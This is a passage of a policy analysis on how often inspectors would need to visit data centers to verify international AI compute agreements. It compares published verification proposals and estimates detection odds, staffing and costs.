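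Most of the proposals cover what to inspect in much more detail than how often to inspect it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe periodic visits, continuous monitoring with inspectors always present, and challenge inspections. They want warning of a violation before a state gains a meaningful advantage, but they do not work out how often inspectors would have to visit to provide it. They leave how to respond to a violation to later research.

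Wasil and colleagues mention the New START nuclear treaty as a precedent. It allowed 18 inspections a year in each country. Eighteen random visits a year spread over 100 data centers would have a 1% chance of catching the 21-day modification at a given center. New START's inspectors counted missiles and warheads at bases, where a violation would usually last much longer than three weeks.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, rather than centering their scheme on scheduled visits. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

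The proposed layers are designed for training runs that use thousands of chips for several months. The H100 example uses enough chips but trains for only two weeks, so it might escape detection by a system designed for longer runs. The layers that rely on people are closest to being ready. Installing the servers in two days would take 16 technicians, any of whom could report it, though a state could pick loyal technicians and watch them closely.

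In the 2025 Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would put purpose-built verification hardware in data centers and send sensitive checks to a separate facility that both sides had inspected. They are less confident about agreements to detect and respond to computing emergencies, which they rate as unverifiable now and only "maybe" verifiable after the same effort.

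The draft treaty, the most specific proposal, requires continuous verification at every declared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, at first with inspectors who have ongoing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents American nuclear power plants, which each have two resident government inspectors, and slaughterhouses, which may not operate without an inspector on site. Declared clusters would also have to be within 12 hours of an international airport. Sensitive sites, such as military data centers, could have more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. That may be politically necessary, but it would weaken human inspection at some of the sites where a government could most easily keep a secret.

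Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their 2026 proposal on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The proposal therefore relies primarily on continuous monitoring and uses visits mainly to follow up on anomalies, with some routine visits to the most important facilities. The database records what negotiators agreed to, so it is weaker evidence of what worked. In the database, bilateral treaties relied on the two sides to inspect each other in 95% of cases. An agreement centered on the United States and China might follow that pattern and use less remote monitoring.

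| Proposal | How often inspectors visit | Notice | Monitoring between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | No interval given | "Short notice" for challenge inspections, with no number of hours | Inspectors always present at certain facilities, as an option |
| Baker and colleagues | No interval in the main findings | None in the main findings | Chip security features, network taps and sensors |
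| Harack and colleagues | No interval in the main findings | None in the main findings | Purpose-built verification hardware |
| Scher and colleagues | Continuous at declared sites, plus up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country | Access within 24 hours for challenge inspections | Inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | No interval given; most visits follow an anomaly or a request | None given | Power-grid, chip-export and cloud data, plus voluntary reports from operators |

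The monitoring in the last row would probably miss the 21-day modification. Power data would show little or nothing at a large site, export data would not show smuggled chips, and a violator would not report itself. Without gate checks or seals, inspectors might see no anomaly to trigger a visit.

The proposals agree more on methods than on timing. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight of them, including the first four in the table. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections and five include tamper-proof cameras. The missing inspection intervals are understandable, because choosing one requires first deciding how large a run to catch, how fast a violator could finish it and how long governments would take to respond.

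The IAEA draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). That schedule is a poor default for AI inspections because an operator could complete the 21-day cycle 17 times in a year.

### How many inspectors the regimes would need

A 90% chance of catching the 21-day modification at one site would require 40 random visits a year, or 4,000 a year across 100 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, a little over two per facility. The AI inspectorate would therefore have to visit each site about 17 times as often.

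If each visit takes three inspectors five days, including travel and the report, 4,000 visits a year would take 60,000 working days. If each inspector works 200 days a year, the inspectorate would need 300 inspectors. The organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 100.

Resident inspectors would save on travel. Stationing two at each of 100 sites during working hours, as at American nuclear plants, would take 200 inspectors. But an operator could install servers at night. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so keeping two on duty would take ten per site, or 1,000 in total. Stationing thirty at each site, the maximum at Votkinsk, would take 3,000.

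Monitoring with ten visits a year to each site, some random and some in response to alarms, would need fewer people. The visits would take 75 inspectors. At the rates in the earlier example, 100 large sites would have 7,300 false sensor alarms and about 170,000 cabinet openings for repairs each year. If software could match 95% of the openings with the operators' repair records, people would have to look into about 15,800 false alarms and unmatched openings. At two hours each, this would take 20 analysts. Perhaps 25 technicians could maintain the sensors.

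| Arrangement for 100 facilities | Staff | Annual pay at $130,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with 10 visits a year to each site | 120 | $16 million |
| Two resident inspectors per site, in working hours | 200 | $26 million |
| 40 random visits a year to each site | 300 | $39 million |
| Two inspectors on duty at each site at all times | 1,000 | $130 million |
| 30 inspectors per site, as at Votkinsk | 3,000 | $390 million |

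These rough estimates leave out managers, interpreters, offices, travel and equipment. Including equipment could change the ranking. Cankaya's design aims for monitoring equipment that costs 1% of the price of the chips. At that rate, equipment for 100 sites with 100,000 H100s each would cost $3.1 billion, so monitoring would need fewer staff but might not cost less overall. Gate checks and seals should cost much less than network taps.

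Pay may be a bigger problem than the number of staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying all 300 inspectors $500,000 would cost $150 million a year, a small sum next to more than $300 billion worth of chips. But most inspectors would not need such rare skills, since a trained technician can read serial numbers and check seals. The inspectorate would need machine learning specialists to examine training records and judge an operator's explanations, and it might have to compete for them with the companies it inspects.

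The assumption of 100 facilities may be too low. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. Many of them contain few AI chips, but if all of them needed 40 visits a year, the inspectorate would need roughly 1,000 to 4,000 inspectors to make between 13,400 and 53,000 annual visits. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would also cover much smaller clusters. The draft would therefore let its technical body order a state to move its chips into fewer facilities. Each merger would reduce the number of visits but put more chips in one place for an operator to misuse.

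Inspectors could replace some visits with video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes walkthroughs in which an auditor watches remotely and directs someone at the data center. These would save most of the travel time, but the operator would control the view, as with carried cameras in centrifuge halls. Walkthroughs would be more useful for checking a single alarm, because an inspector could ask to see a particular cabinet and its serial numbers within minutes.

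### Disagreements about visits, monitoring and hidden sites

The main argument for continuous monitoring is that violations can be quick. An operator with 10,000 accelerators could finish a prohibited run in three days, and no affordable number of visits would reliably catch it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that physical visits could start now but would take too much labor to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect chip owners to find ways around today's remote monitoring, so they would keep inspectors on site or the chips switched off until better technology exists, which they think could take two to five years.

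This position requires the most of governments. A state that would accept a dozen visits a year might refuse to sign an agreement with permanent foreign inspectors. The technology is also unproven, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge by rating these rules unverifiable today.

Supporters of random visits can argue that deterrence does not require certain detection. Six or seven visits a year would give the 32% chance of detection that was enough to deter cheating in Gan's model of an AI pause. Daley recalls a negotiation over similar numbers in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

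Three random visits a year to a site would have a 16% chance of detecting the 21-day modification, and seven would have a 33% chance. The comparison with 1963 is not exact, because inspectors then would have investigated suspicious tremors instead of arriving at random, making each visit far more likely to find a violation. Visits alone are most convincing for slow violations with moderate benefits, and least convincing for a short run that a government expects to be decisive.

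Other researchers doubt that declared sites should be inspectors' main concern. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the first part of enforcement to fail is finding hidden sites. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment. The H100 example uses well below that. A carefully concealed site might escape detection even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. The study estimates that further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for.

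This objection is strong for small runs. A state that has both hidden chips and a hidden building can choose whichever site is less likely to be discovered. If the hidden building had a 30% chance of discovery, raising the chance at declared sites from 50% to 90% would do little to deter that state. Money for more inspectors at declared sites would then be better spent on intelligence work, whistleblower rewards or tracking new chips.

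The objection is weaker when the run is very large or most of the violator's accelerators are already on the register. Declared sites would also become the easiest place to cheat if inspectors stopped watching them. How much to spend on inspecting them therefore depends on how complete the first chip inventory is, and inspectors of declared facilities are less able to check that than any other part of an agreement.
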